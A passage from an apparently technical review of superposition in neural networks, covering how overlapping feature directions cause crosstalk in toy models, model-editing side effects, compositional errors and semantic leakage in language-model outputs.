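The network depended heavily on the other words in a passage to reconstruct words about the Beatles. It reconstructed "Beatles" and the band members' surnames fairly well in real passages, but almost not at all when each appeared alone. The other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test passages containing "Beatles". When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and the ReLU suppressed most of the false signal.

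Limited space and weight decay both encourage this arrangement. With 200 dimensions, words of similar meaning formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions but returned when weight decay was added. Storing $d$ separate features takes vectors whose squared lengths total about $d$. If the features are so strongly correlated that they vary in only $m$ independent ways, a total of $m$ is enough, so weight decay favours the shared arrangement.

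One network can use both kinds of storage. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words well enough to meet the researchers' threshold, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout. The researchers do not have a full theory of when each kind of storage dominates.

A task can also give two items similar vectors when they aren't correlated in the training data. In another experiment, a network learned the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, such as that Seattle is north-west of Denver. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the data contained no correlations between particular cities. The task still led the network to give neighbouring cities similar coordinates within their vectors. A linear map could recover a city's coordinates from its vector, even for cities the researchers hadn't used to fit the map.

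### Recognising pairs of names

Recognising which first names belong with which last names is slightly harder than copying a list of features, because the network must combine features. The input marks one first name and one last name, and the output must indicate whether together they name one of eight famous athletes, including Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan.

Six neurons are enough for a handcrafted solution that uses superposition. Each athlete has a three-digit binary code, and each possible value of each digit has its own neuron. A neuron has a bias of −1 and receives 1 from every first name and every last name whose code has its digit value. It therefore outputs 1 if both names have that value and 0 otherwise. The network adds the six outputs and subtracts 2.5, so only a pair that matches on all three digits gets a positive score.

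| Name | Matching digits | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 3 | 0.5 | famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 2 | −0.5 | not famous |
| Babe Jordan | 0 | −2.5 | not famous |

Each neuron responds to four unrelated athletes, and the number of neurons grows only with the logarithm of the number of athletes. With 64 athletes, 12 neurons would be enough. But of the 56 wrong pairs among eight athletes, 24 miss the threshold by only 0.5. A small disturbance could make the network accept "Peyton Ruth" while it still firmly rejects "Babe Jordan". The two pairs differ only because the arbitrary codes for Manning and Ruth happen to be similar.

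A six-neuron network trained on this task used this method only in part. A couple of neurons raised the output for famous pairs, while others worked two at a time to lower it for wrong ones. The second method gives each first name a number and the matching last name its negative, so the numbers for a correct pair add up to zero. If Babe has 1, Ruth −1, Peyton 2 and Manning −2, then "Babe Ruth" adds up to 0 and "Peyton Ruth" to 1. Two neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(s)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$, together detect any nonzero sum $s$ and lower the output.

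These two neurons could in principle recognise any number of pairs, as long as no name belongs to more than one pair and the numbers are precise enough. Researchers also trained a two-neuron network to use this method, although it needed favourable starting weights or other help. Every correct pair gives the same result, which shows that the person is famous but not who they are, so later layers could not look up that person's sport. The handcrafted six-neuron network preserves the person's identity.

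The two methods give the same answers to every question in the task, so a behavioural test alone would have trouble identifying the method. They would tend to make different mistakes, however. In the second method, the near misses are pairs whose numbers happen to be close.

Researchers can misunderstand a network's mechanism even when its loss is low. Shi and colleagues review a dispute about a network with 50 neurons that had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It had a lower loss than a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, so its designers concluded that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. Later researchers found that the design had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

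A third team removed the mixing and trained the network to minimise the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. The fourth power penalises large errors more heavily. The features in this network did share neurons, in a code similar to the handcrafted one for names. Each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. When the team moved one feature's pattern of activity onto another feature's neurons, the output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

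### What small networks leave out

Most of these networks receive a ready-made list of features and have to copy it or apply a simple function to it. A language model has to find useful features and combine them over many layers to predict text. Its features also differ widely in frequency and importance, while most toy experiments give every feature the same frequency and importance. *Toy Models of Superposition* presents superposition itself as likely to carry over to real networks, but the geometric shapes as much less certain to do so.

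The cleanest results also come from selected runs. Training often fails in two dimensions, so researchers trained the same network several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. For one set of small networks, they kept the best of 1,000 runs. Henighan and colleagues found that some failed runs placed the examples on two circles of different sizes instead of one. Developers can't train a large language model 1,000 times and pick the best, so the way it arranges its features may depend more on its random starting point.

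Small networks also exaggerate the effect of any single overlap. An accidental overlap between two particular items should be about 14 times weaker in a model with 4,096 dimensions than in a network with 20, unless training has moved the items' directions closer together. In the larger model, one such overlap would rarely change an answer unless the top answers already had nearly equal scores.

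## Measurements inside trained language models

A trained language model does not come with a list of its features or facts, so researchers have to find where the model represents any two of them before measuring whether the two interfere.

### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

In 2023, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied how the language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports each of 1,500 athletes plays. Like Barry Sobel's name, each athlete's name has several tokens, so the model has no single learned vector in which to store the athlete's sport.

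The team found roughly where the lookup happens. Early attention layers combine the parts of the name at its last token. Several early MLP layers then turn this combination into a vector from which a linear map can extract the sport. When the team took five of these layers out of the model and gave them only the sum of the name's token vectors, they still produced the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

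How they did so was much harder to establish. No single layer or small group of neurons contained the facts. Cutting the connections between layers broke the lookup, so the layers weren't all doing the same work in parallel. One hypothesis was that the earlier layers turn each full name into an arbitrary code, which the later layers map to a sport. If so, there may be no meaningful step between the name and the answer. The team also trained small networks to memorise arbitrary labels for pairs of whole numbers, and these were no easier to interpret.

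The team recommended treating the early layers as a lookup table and studying the vectors that come out of it. This fits the division between lookup and selection that Rohweder and colleagues propose, but it limits what researchers can learn about false links. If the table returns the wrong sport for a name, the best explanation available may be that two arbitrary codes were similar.

### Directions for known and unknown names

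A simple associative memory returns crosstalk when queried about an unfamiliar item. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, found that language models have a partial remedy for this. They asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they excluded the rest.

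They then used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active at the last token of a name for known items but not unknown ones, or the reverse. The best features distinguished the two groups for all four kinds of item and came from the middle layers. A feature for unknown items responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to a made-up Beatles song, "Turquoise Submarine". The labels are rough, because a model can sometimes guess a fact about an item it doesn't know, so the researchers also tested 283 songs released after the models' training data ended, where the "unknown" features were active more often and the "known" features less often.

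Developers fine-tuned the chat version of Gemma 2 to decline some questions it can't answer. Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2B chat model 100 questions about unknown items of each kind. Adding the "unknown" direction to its hidden states raised the refusal rate to almost 100% for every kind, while adding the "known" direction lowered it slightly. The model also declined to say where LeBron James was born when the "unknown" direction was added, and invented a birth date for Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player, when the "known" direction was added. Effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were similar but weaker.

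The steering vectors were about twice as long as the hidden states, so these figures are weak evidence of how strongly the directions act in ordinary use. A second experiment is more convincing because it removes a signal the model already produces, instead of adding one far larger than normal. The researchers altered the model's weights so that no layer could write along the "unknown" direction, and refusals fell sharply.

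Steering with the "unknown" direction also weakened the attention heads that copy facts from a name to the end of the question, which should block crosstalk as well as real facts. However, the direction tracks whether the name is familiar, not whether the model knows the particular fact. In a question about the job of a man who likes yellow, every word is familiar, so the direction would presumably stay inactive and not prevent a spurious answer.

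### How far the keys of real facts overlap

Crosstalk depends on the overlap between keys, which researchers can measure directly. *How Linearly Associative Are Memories in Large Language Models?* (Gupta, Sindhu and Anumanchipalli, 2025) treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as an associative memory whose keys are the layer's neuron values. In the three models studied, GPT-2 XL, Pythia and Llama 2 7B, the keys of randomly selected tokens were fairly close to orthogonal, but the keys at the names of people and things in factual statements were much less so.

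A memory can therefore have little crosstalk for most tokens but a good deal for the items whose facts it stores. Random tokens are a poor test of this because they have little in common, whereas the subjects of factual statements are often names of the same kind. The difference matters when changing one stored fact without affecting the rest.

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out how much one such edit disturbs other facts. Several popular editing methods change a weight matrix $W$ so that it returns a new value $v_e$ for the key $k_e$, while changing the outputs for all other keys as little as possible. The solution is

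$$W' = W + \frac{(v_e - Wk_e)\,(C^{-1}k_e)^{\top}}{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_e}, \qquad C = \sum_i k_i k_i^{\top}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by another key $k_j$ shows that the output for that key changes by $p_{ej}\,(v_e - Wk_e)$, where

$$p_{ej} = \frac{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^{\top}C^{-1}k_e}.$$

This number measures how much the two keys overlap after whitening. The edit does not affect the other fact if the number is 0, and the other fact receives the whole change if it is 1.

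In the example with three people's favourite colours, Ann's and Anna's keys have a cosine of 0.8, but $p$ between them is exactly 0, so an editor could change Ann's colour without affecting Anna's. This works because the three keys are linearly independent. The keys cannot all be linearly independent if a memory has more of them than each key has entries. The average interference, measured by $p^2$ over all pairs, is then at least the square of the Welch bound for any choice of keys.

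The minimum overlap is very small, however. Keys in the language model GPT-J have 16,384 entries, so the minimum corresponds to a typical $p$ of about 0.008. If the overlaps have random signs, 100 edits would together change the output for another fact by only about 8% of one edit's effect. Yet Hu and colleagues note that common methods make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of edits. The minimum overlap is too small to explain that, so either some keys overlap far more than they have to, or the edits change outputs by much more than an ordinary fact contributes.

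Hu and colleagues found direct evidence of the first when they computed $p$ for all pairs among 128 facts in 11 models. Most values lay near 0, but a small number were very large. The peak at 0 is weak evidence of how training arranges facts, because whitening itself pushes vectors towards right angles. The large values are more informative because they remained despite whitening.

Hu and colleagues also report that larger models have less overlap. Part of their evidence is kurtosis, which is high when a distribution has a sharp peak and long tails. It depends on a distribution's shape but not its width, so a higher value need not mean smaller overlaps. Their plots for four models are better evidence, because they show the values clustering more tightly around 0 as model size increases.

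### Names that share an ending

Some of the large overlaps recurred in the same places across GPT-2 models of three sizes and GPT-J. One was between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky. The pair's $p$ in the first layer was above 0.95 in all four models and 1.00 in GPT-J. Editing that layer to change Mayakovsky's native language to French also changed Bukovsky's to French. Hu and colleagues attribute such overlaps to closely related meanings, pointing out that both men were native Russian speakers. Another pair was "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1", which come from different companies.

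Spelling seems a better explanation. Editing methods of this kind usually take the key at the last token of a name, and the names in each pair end in the same letters or digits. GPT-J's MLP and attention layers run in parallel, so its first MLP layer receives only the current token's vector. Two names with the same last token then have identical keys in that layer, which would make $p$ exactly 1.00. This would also explain why the four models agree, because they all split text into tokens in the same way.

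If this is right, the link between the two men is spurious in the first layer, even though they share a language. Later layers, which combine all the tokens of a name, could separate the two men again, so an edit to the first layer is a poor test of how the whole model distinguishes two people.

### Predicting which facts an edit disturbs

In *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the side effects of editing a fact. For each fact, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, in a middle layer known to matter for recall. They compared the cosine between two facts' hidden states with how much editing one fact changed the model's output for the other. Across five editing methods and three models, the cosine's rank correlation was 0.80 to 0.92 with the change in output scores and 0.70 to 0.85 with the change in the log probability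 of the original answer. An older predictor, which compares the gradients of the two facts, had correlations of 0.31 to 0.69.

These correlations are high, but they don't show that unrelated facts interfere strongly. Baser and colleagues chose their 1,000 pairs to cover a wide range of side effects, which tends to produce a higher correlation than random sampling. The pairs also came from a collection that includes related facts, so some of the correlation may reflect ordinary similarity. A stronger test would repeat the calculation with only pairs that people judge to be unrelated.

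*Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points out that tests of model editing usually check a fixed list of facts with a known relation to the edited one, so they miss unexpected damage elsewhere.

Some spreading is desirable. If an edit moves a person's home from Cairo to Paris, their country of residence should change from Egypt to France. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) treats overlapping keys as a sign that an edit will carry over to a neighbouring fact, but finds that more overlap is not always better. The formula for $p$ suggests that this is because the neighbouring fact receives a scaled copy of the same change, when it may need a different one.

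Editing may also not replace the stored fact at all. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that two common methods work by making the model attend too strongly to the edited subject, which keeps the original fact from reaching the output. A sparse mask over the weights, trained on a small set of edits, recovered the original answers for other edited facts as well. Some of the damage after an edit may therefore come from the editing method and not from overlap in the original memory.

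### Pairs of unrelated features

Researchers who run editing experiments start with facts and look for side effects, but Gong and colleagues started with overlapping features that had unrelated descriptions. They used a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features for each layer of Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. They counted two features as unrelated if the similarity of their descriptions, measured with an embedding model, was below a cut-off, and they tried four cut-offs from 0.40 down to 0.15.

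After they controlled for the similarity of the two features' descriptions, steering with one feature still affected the other more when the features overlapped more. For every test sentence, they kept the steering strength with the largest effect, so the results show how far steering can move the output, not how much these features interfere in ordinary text.

Some neurons had strong connections to more than 500 features. Amplifying these neurons changed the output dramatically, but switching them off had less effect than switching off neurons with fewer connections. A steering experiment that only amplified them would therefore make them look far more important than they normally are.

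Another test changed only the input text. The researchers placed a short piece of text typical of one feature before a prompt, then recorded how often words of the target type appeared among the model's 30 most likely next tokens. In each cell below, the first figure is for text from features that overlap strongly with the target but are unrelated to it in meaning, and the second is for random text:

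| Model | Locations | Numbers | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 36.9% / 35.1% | 35.2% / 34.3% | 23.1% / 28.6% |
| GPT-2 Small | 18.4% / 16.4% | 30.3% / 34.7% | 25.9% / 21.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% / 18.2% | 31.9% / 30.6% | 20.1% / 17.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.7% / 10.7% | 29.9% / 27.2% | 20.4% / 20.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.2% / 24.5% | 8.9% / 7.1% | 48.2% / 42.2% |

The overlapping pairs came from the two small models, so the last three rows show whether the links carry over to larger ones. In all nine comparisons in those rows, the rate was higher with the overlapping text, by an average of 2.5 percentage points. For locations in Llama 3.1 8B, text about locations themselves raised the rate to 33.8%, and the overlapping text had about a sixth of that effect.

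The pattern is less orderly than a simple account of interference would predict. In the small models, where the researchers found the pairs, overlapping text did worse than random text in two of the six comparisons. For numbers, weakly overlapping text did better than strongly overlapping text in four of the five models. In Gemma 2 9B, even text about locations was no better than random text at bringing up locations. Gong and colleagues tested eight types of target and report unclear transfer for several of the others. An effect does seem to carry over to larger models, but it is small and depends on the subject.

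### Failures to combine concepts

If overlapping directions interfere, a model should have trouble with questions that require it to keep two such concepts apart. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested this by predicting a model's errors from the angles between concepts, without first running the combined question. For the set $S$ of directions involved in a question, they define compositional interference as

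$$\mathrm{CI}(S) = \max_{i \in S}\; \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{j \in S} |\cos(a_i, a_j)|.$$

When there are only two directions, ranking questions by this score is the same as ranking them by the size of the cosine.

The first experiments used small transformers that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Each training set had 100,000 examples, but the sets covered between 4% and 80% of the possible commands. In models trained on more combinations of concepts, the vectors for individual concepts were closer to orthogonal. Within a single model, errors were more likely on commands whose concept vectors overlapped more, and command length did not explain the difference.

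The researchers then tested Llama 3.2 3B on two-step questions, such as "What is the birth year of the author of *1984*?" They kept only questions for which the model could answer both steps separately, so any failure had to come from combining them. In this example, one vector came from the question about the book's author and the other from the question about George Orwell's birth year. Across groups of questions sorted by interference score, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.855.

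That correlation describes group averages, which hide most of the variation between individual questions. The score also predicted errors on single questions better than the model's overall failure rate did, but not well enough for a developer to be confident that the model will get a particular question wrong.

The same method worked for facts in different languages. Lu and colleagues took a fact's vector from an English sentence and compared it with a set of directions typical of the target language. In every language they tested, errors were more common for facts whose vectors overlapped more with those directions. A developer could use this overlap to decide which facts to translate and test first.

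They had to subtract a large shared component from the vectors to get these results. Hidden states from the same kind of prompt tend to cluster together, so their raw cosines mostly reflect the form of the question. Baser and colleagues computed cosines directly from the hidden states, which is another reason to suspect that part of their correlation comes from similar kinds of fact.

These results don't establish that overlap causes the errors, because rare concepts may have poorly separated vectors and also be hard to combine simply because the model has seen little of them. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) makes this plausible. It found that linear representations of a relation form once the terms involved are frequent enough in the training text, and that their formation correlates with accurate recall. Requiring the model to answer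 the separate steps correctly removes the rarest facts but not all differences in frequency. A more direct test would be to change the angle between two concepts' vectors and check whether the answer changes.

The wrong answers would also help show whether two steps interfere. If they do, the model should often return the answer to the wrong step, such as "George Orwell" instead of a year. Ravfogel and colleagues saw errors of this kind in small networks with too few dimensions, where most wrong answers were other facts about the same person.

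### Overlap that reflects meaning

Overlap can also be part of what a model has correctly learned. In psychological surveys, people who call something soft also tend to call it kind, and three broad scales (good or bad, strong or weak, active or passive) capture much of how people rate words. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, looked for the same structure in the embedding tables of Google's Gemma 3 models.

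The study used 28 scales, such as kind–cruel and foolish–wise. To find a direction for each scale, the researchers subtracted the vectors of opposite words and averaged the differences over ten pairs. Across 301 words from a survey of 1,750 Americans, the words' positions along these directions had correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 with human ratings. Three components captured 40% to 55% of the variation across the 28 scales, whereas they would capture 11% if the scales were independent and varied equally.

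Many pairs of directions had cosines below 0.05, but many others had cosines between 0.1 and 0.3. Random directions in Gemma 3 12B, whose vectors have 3,840 entries, would typically have a cosine of 0.016. That baseline is somewhat too low because word vectors don't spread equally in all directions. The survey provides better evidence that the overlap is not accidental. Across pairs of scales, the cosines correlated at 0.76 with how strongly people's ratings on the two scales went together.

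Kozlowski and colleagues then moved a word's vector along one scale and asked the model to judge the word on another. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call winter kind. This side effect is expected from the geometry, because a step of length $c$ along direction $a$ moves the vector by $c\cos(a,b)$ along direction $b$. The side effects grew with the cosine and reached about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. The researchers changed a word's vector by only about a third of its length, so their test is closer to normal conditions than Ferrando and colleagues' steering.

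They conclude that researchers should not assume such side effects are random noise. Whitening, which removes much of the overlap, also lowered agreement with human ratings by about 20%. This is a good reason not to treat orthogonal features as the ideal.

An overlap that reflects human associations can still lead to an unsupported conclusion, as with yellow and school buses. It would also be unsupported to conclude that a winter is kind because it is beautiful.

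Lu and colleagues measure only harmful overlap, although overlap can also help, as it did for correlated words in small networks. They leave open how to tell from geometry alone whether an overlap will help or harm.

### Why different models share the same links

Accidental overlaps should differ between training runs, as they did in the two-seed test by Olah and colleagues. It is therefore puzzling that Gong and colleagues found some pairs in both Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small, which have different designs and training texts. One of these pairs links locations with data types in programming languages. Gong and colleagues conclude on their conference poster that superposition in large language models "is NOT random".

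Comparing cosines is a reasonable way to look for links shared between models. *Features of SAEs are universal* describes models trained from different seeds whose features match only after an unknown rotation of the whole space. A sparse autoencoder trained on one copy of Pythia therefore reconstructed the hidden states of other copies less accurately than always guessing the average would, in all but the earliest layers. Rotation leaves every angle unchanged, so the cosine between two features can be the same in two models even if both features point in different directions in each model.

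The shared pairs had cosines above 0.4, which crowding among random directions can't explain. A layer of Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions, and among 32,768 random directions the closest of all 540 million pairs would have a cosine of about 0.28. In GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, it would be about 0.23. Training the language models or fitting the autoencoders must have brought these pairs closer together.

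Gong and colleagues found 459,229 such pairs, but this number is hard to interpret. They matched pairs between the two models by the similarity of their descriptions, with a threshold of 0.5, so the matched features may not represent the same thing. Suppose 100 features in GPT-2 Small resemble one member of a Pythia pair and 100 resemble the other, giving 10,000 combinations. If one unrelated pair in 10,000 has a cosine above 0.4, we would expect about one match by chance. Sparse autoencoders also tend to split a concept into several features, such as separate features for different dog breeds, so one underlying link can be counted many times. The effects in larger models don't depend on this count, but they are small.

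Poor descriptions could also make related features look unrelated. Two language models reviewed the shared pairs, and at least one of them saw a plausible connection in 27.7%. In a second test, a model had to choose which of two pairs was more closely related, where both had equally dissimilar descriptions but only one overlapped strongly. It chose the overlapping pair 64.3% of the time. If it always chose correctly when there was a real connection and guessed otherwise, real connections would account for about 29% of the pairs, since

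$$0.29 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.29) \approx 0.643.$$

The two estimates agree well, but both rely on what a language model can recognise from short descriptions. Both reviewers rejected a link between Beethoven and frustration, but Gong and colleagues suggest that texts about Beethoven often mention suffering because he went deaf. The true share of explicable pairs could therefore be well above 29%. Errors by the model that wrote the descriptions are less likely to be why pairs seemed unrelated, since the main results held with descriptions from a different model.

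The Beethoven example suggests that similar training text can give different models the same overlaps, even between things that no one would describe as related. Pythia and GPT-2 learned from different collections, but both collections are largely English from the internet and would share many word patterns. Names of countries and cities, for instance, are common values in code and data tables, which could connect locations with data types. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* found that a rule relating linear structure to word frequency, fitted on one model, also worked for another. Further support comes from Kozlowski and colleagues, who found similar overlaps in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and these followed human associations.

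Models may also agree because they split words in similar ways, as with Mayakovsky and Bukovsky. The forum post *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* compared how several models with roughly one to three billion parameters arrange the same inputs. A score of 1 means the arrangements are identical up to rotation and size. After a correction for bias, models from different families scored at most about 0.2. The final layers of two Llama models were much more alike, partly because the models share a set of tokens, according to the post.

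Because the score between families is so low, there could be a good deal of accidental overlap alongside the shared links. For the pairs that Gong and colleagues selected, the most likely explanation seems to be common patterns in the training text, together with descriptions that miss indirect connections. One could test this by training two models on the same text from different seeds, and a third on text without the passages that connect the two features. If the explanation is right, the overlap should appear in the first two models and weaken or disappear in the third.

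## Prompting tests of unrelated words affecting an answer

An overlap between two directions affects users only if it changes what the model writes. Researchers test for this by adding an irrelevant word to a prompt and comparing the answers with and without it.

### Semantic leakage and its measurement

Gonen and colleagues call this effect semantic leakage, defined as an undue influence of a prompt word's meaning on the output. They wrote 109 test prompts, such as "He likes koalas. His favorite food is", and paired each with a control prompt that leaves out the concept, here "His favorite food is". GPT-4o completed the test prompt with "eucalyptus leaves", which koalas eat and people do not. A word's literal meaning can affect the output even when the prompt uses the word in an idiom. One prompt described a woman who got cold feet when it was her turn to speak, then hurt herself the next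 day, and GPT-4 wrote that she had hurt her ankle.

To score a pair of prompts, a separate embedding model measures how similar each answer is to the concept:

$$\text{score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept}, \text{test}) > \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept}, \text{control}) \\ 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept}, \text{test}) < \mathrm{sim}(\text{concept}, \text{control}) \\ 0.5 & \text{if they are equal.} \end{cases}$$

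The average score is the Leak-Rate. If the concept has no effect, it should be about 50%.

Gonen and colleagues tested 13 GPT and Llama models, sampling ten answers per prompt at each of four temperatures (settings for how random the output is). These models are now several generations old, so the rates describe the state of the field in 2024. All 13 models scored above 50% with each of three similarity measures. Here are five of them:

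| Model | BERTScore | SentenceBERT | OpenAI embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 70.8% | 61.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 76.9% | 70.4% | 85.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.8% | 64.9% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 71.6% | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 76.3% | 71.2% | 77.3% |

Llama models trained to follow instructions generally leaked more than the base versions, which were trained only to predict text. Gonen and colleagues suggest that instruction training rewards specific answers over generic ones.

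Two people who did not know the purpose of the study also judged which answer was closer to the concept. Their judgements gave Llama 3 70B Instruct a Leak-Rate of 66.7%, somewhat below the automatic scores. If the concept pulls a fraction $q$ of the answers towards itself and the rest split evenly, the Leak-Rate is $q + (1-q)/2$, so a rate of 66.7% means the concept affected about a third of the answers. The researchers wrote prompts they expected to leak, so the proportion in ordinary use could be much lower.

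The effect also crosses languages. When the concept was in Chinese or Hebrew and the rest of the prompt was in English, human judges found that GPT-4o's Leak-Rate was similar to its rate in English. Shared spelling can't explain this, though it probably explains the overlap between Mayakovsky and Bukovsky.

### Model size and copying

If accidental overlaps caused most leakage, leakage should generally decrease as models get wider. *Scaling Down Semantic Leakage* (Smilga, 2025) tested four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and found no such decrease. On the original 109 prompts, Leak-Rates from the smallest model to the largest were 69%, 75%, 83% and 75% with BERTScore, and 78%, 79%, 74% and 81% with SentenceBERT. On 720 new prompts about colours, the smallest model leaked least by both measures.

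This is only weak evidence against accidental overlap, because the concept often had no effect on the smallest models' output. The 0.5B model continued "She saw a" with a tree in the yard whatever colour the house was. The 3B model's high scores, by contrast, came mostly from repeating the prompt, as when it followed a cake with "tangerine orange" icing with candles of the same colour. The metric can also count a sensible repetition as leakage, such as a woman seeing a green house after the prompt says the house was painted green.

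Models' tendency to repeat words from the prompt may have a separate cause. *Llama See, Llama Do* (Niu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that language models raise the probability of any token that has already appeared in the prompt, even a random one, an effect the researchers call contextual entrainment. Unlikely tokens could become 10 to 100 times as probable. In Llama 3.1 8B, they looked for the attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) responsible for this effect. For questions about capital cities, they identified 36 of the model's 1,024 heads. A distracting city in the prompt normally ranked about 38th among possible next tokens, but when they switched off those heads, it fell to about 1,290th.

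In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, Zheng and Shi (2026) studied a similar case, in which the sentence "The capital of Japan is Tokyo" makes a model more likely to name Tokyo as the capital of China. They searched for the responsible heads using 19 types of relation at once. Switching off these heads worked about as well as switching off heads chosen for one particular relation, which suggests that much of the copying mechanism is shared across relations.

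Copying can happen without overlapping directions or any correlation between the two words in the training data, so a leakage test has to rule it out separately. Copying could explain the tangerine candles but not the eucalyptus leaves, because "eucalyptus" does not appear in the prompt. It also seems to depend on model size differently than leakage does. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models and found that the tendency to repeat whole sentences from the prompt gradually weakened with model size.

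### When the concept belongs to someone else

The koala prompt allows a charitable explanation, that the model is trying to build a coherent picture of one eccentric man. To test this, Chen and colleagues took 246 concepts from 21 categories and put each into three versions of a prompt:

| Who likes koalas? | Prompt |
|---|---|
| The same person, without a name | He likes koalas. His favorite food is |
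| The same person, named | Henry likes koalas. Henry's favorite food is |
| A different person | Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is |

They gave the resulting 738 prompts to nine models: the base and instruction-tuned versions of four small open models, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model's Leak-Rate stayed well above 50% when the question was about Michael. Four of the nine had a higher Leak-Rate in this version than when both sentences were about the same man, which is roughly the split we would expect if it made no difference who liked koalas.

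The result shows that leakage does not depend on building a profile of one person. The models may confuse the two men, or they may correctly associate the liking for koalas with Henry and still give answers that lean towards koalas. Asking the models which man likes koalas would help distinguish these explanations.

### Gender stereotypes

Chen and colleagues then tested whether stereotypes spread in the same way. They collected 124 concepts that people associate with women or men, such as cosmetics stores and hardware stores. In the direct condition, a person engaged with the concept, as in "Someone shopped at a cosmetics store." In the indirect condition, the person was only near it, as in "Someone walked past a cosmetics store." The model had to give the person's likely gender. Control prompts mentioned no such concept, only "some store" or a walk down the street.

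In the indirect condition, concepts associated with women raised the share of female answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Averaged over all the gendered concepts, the shift towards the stereotype was 73% as large as in the direct condition.

To look for the bias before the models wrote anything, the researchers measured next-token probabilities in four base models after the first sentence alone. They calculated the odds of female words such as "She" against male words such as "He". The log odds moved towards the stereotype by an average of 0.81 in the direct condition and 0.66 in the indirect one, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and 1.9, so random sampling didn't create the bias. The study examined the models' outputs but not their hidden states, so it cannot show where inside the model the link arises.

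Another limitation is that even gender-neutral controls, such as a coffee shop, moved the log odds towards female words in the indirect condition, by 0.11 to 0.23 depending on the model. This drift largely cancels out in the averages above, because it adds to the shift for female concepts and subtracts from the shift for male ones.

A more serious problem is that some of the indirect sentences are real evidence about gender. One template describes someone who saw an online advertisement for the store, and advertisers often choose their audience by gender. Another describes someone waiting for a bus outside the store, which is much weaker evidence. Reporting the shift separately for each template would show how much of the effect is spurious.

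### Is leakage a reasonable inference?

Gonen and colleagues acknowledge that people disagree about whether leakage is surprising. One defence of the model's answer is that speakers usually mention things for a reason. "He likes yellow. He works as a" sounds like a riddle or the start of a children's story, so a reader might expect the colour to matter. "School bus driver" could then be a fair guess at what the writer has in mind, even though it would be a poor guess about a real man's job.

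The Leak-Rate cannot show whether leakage is undue. Gonen and colleagues define leakage as undue only if the connection is stronger than in natural text, but their control prompts measure what happens when the concept is missing. Neighbouring sentences in ordinary text tend to share a topic, so a perfect predictor of text would also score above 50%. A better baseline would be how people complete the same prompts. People might show some leakage too, since seeing one word affects how they respond to related words, an effect psychologists call semantic priming.

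The Henry and Michael result makes it unlikely that models are only inferring one man's character. It does not refute the broader claim that models treat everything in a prompt as relevant, because a writer may have a reason for putting Henry and Michael side by side, and a model could be responding to that.

A stronger test is to tell the model that the word should not matter. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to mention or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A model then read two stories written with different secrets and picked the one with a given secret, so guessing would give 50%. Five of the seven models tested, all released in 2025 or early 2026, scored between 64% and 79%. No story contained its secret word, but when the secret was "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to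 polish a great lens.

The user states their intentions explicitly here, so the lens is poorly explained as an attempt to work out what the user wants. The study also tested the prompt without the request for secrecy, and readers identified the word in 97% to 100% of comparisons for four of five models. These higher rates are weaker evidence of a spurious link, because a user who tells a storyteller "Your word is 'lighthouse'" probably wants a lighthouse in the story.

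The secret word still affected what models wrote when Holtzman and West gave the stricter instruction to avoid anything associated with it. Most models wrote about something conspicuously different. With "patience" as the secret, Claude Opus 4.6 described a man smashing a plate and speeding down a road. The effect depends on how much freedom the task allows, since short jokes revealed nothing about the secret. Claude Opus 4.6 told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words.

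Larger models also revealed more in this test. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no detectable effect, while a 70-billion-parameter version reached 84%. If accidental overlap caused the effect, larger models should reveal less. However, each model normally judged its own stories, so the small models may have missed clues that a better reader would have found.

### Facts about the wrong item

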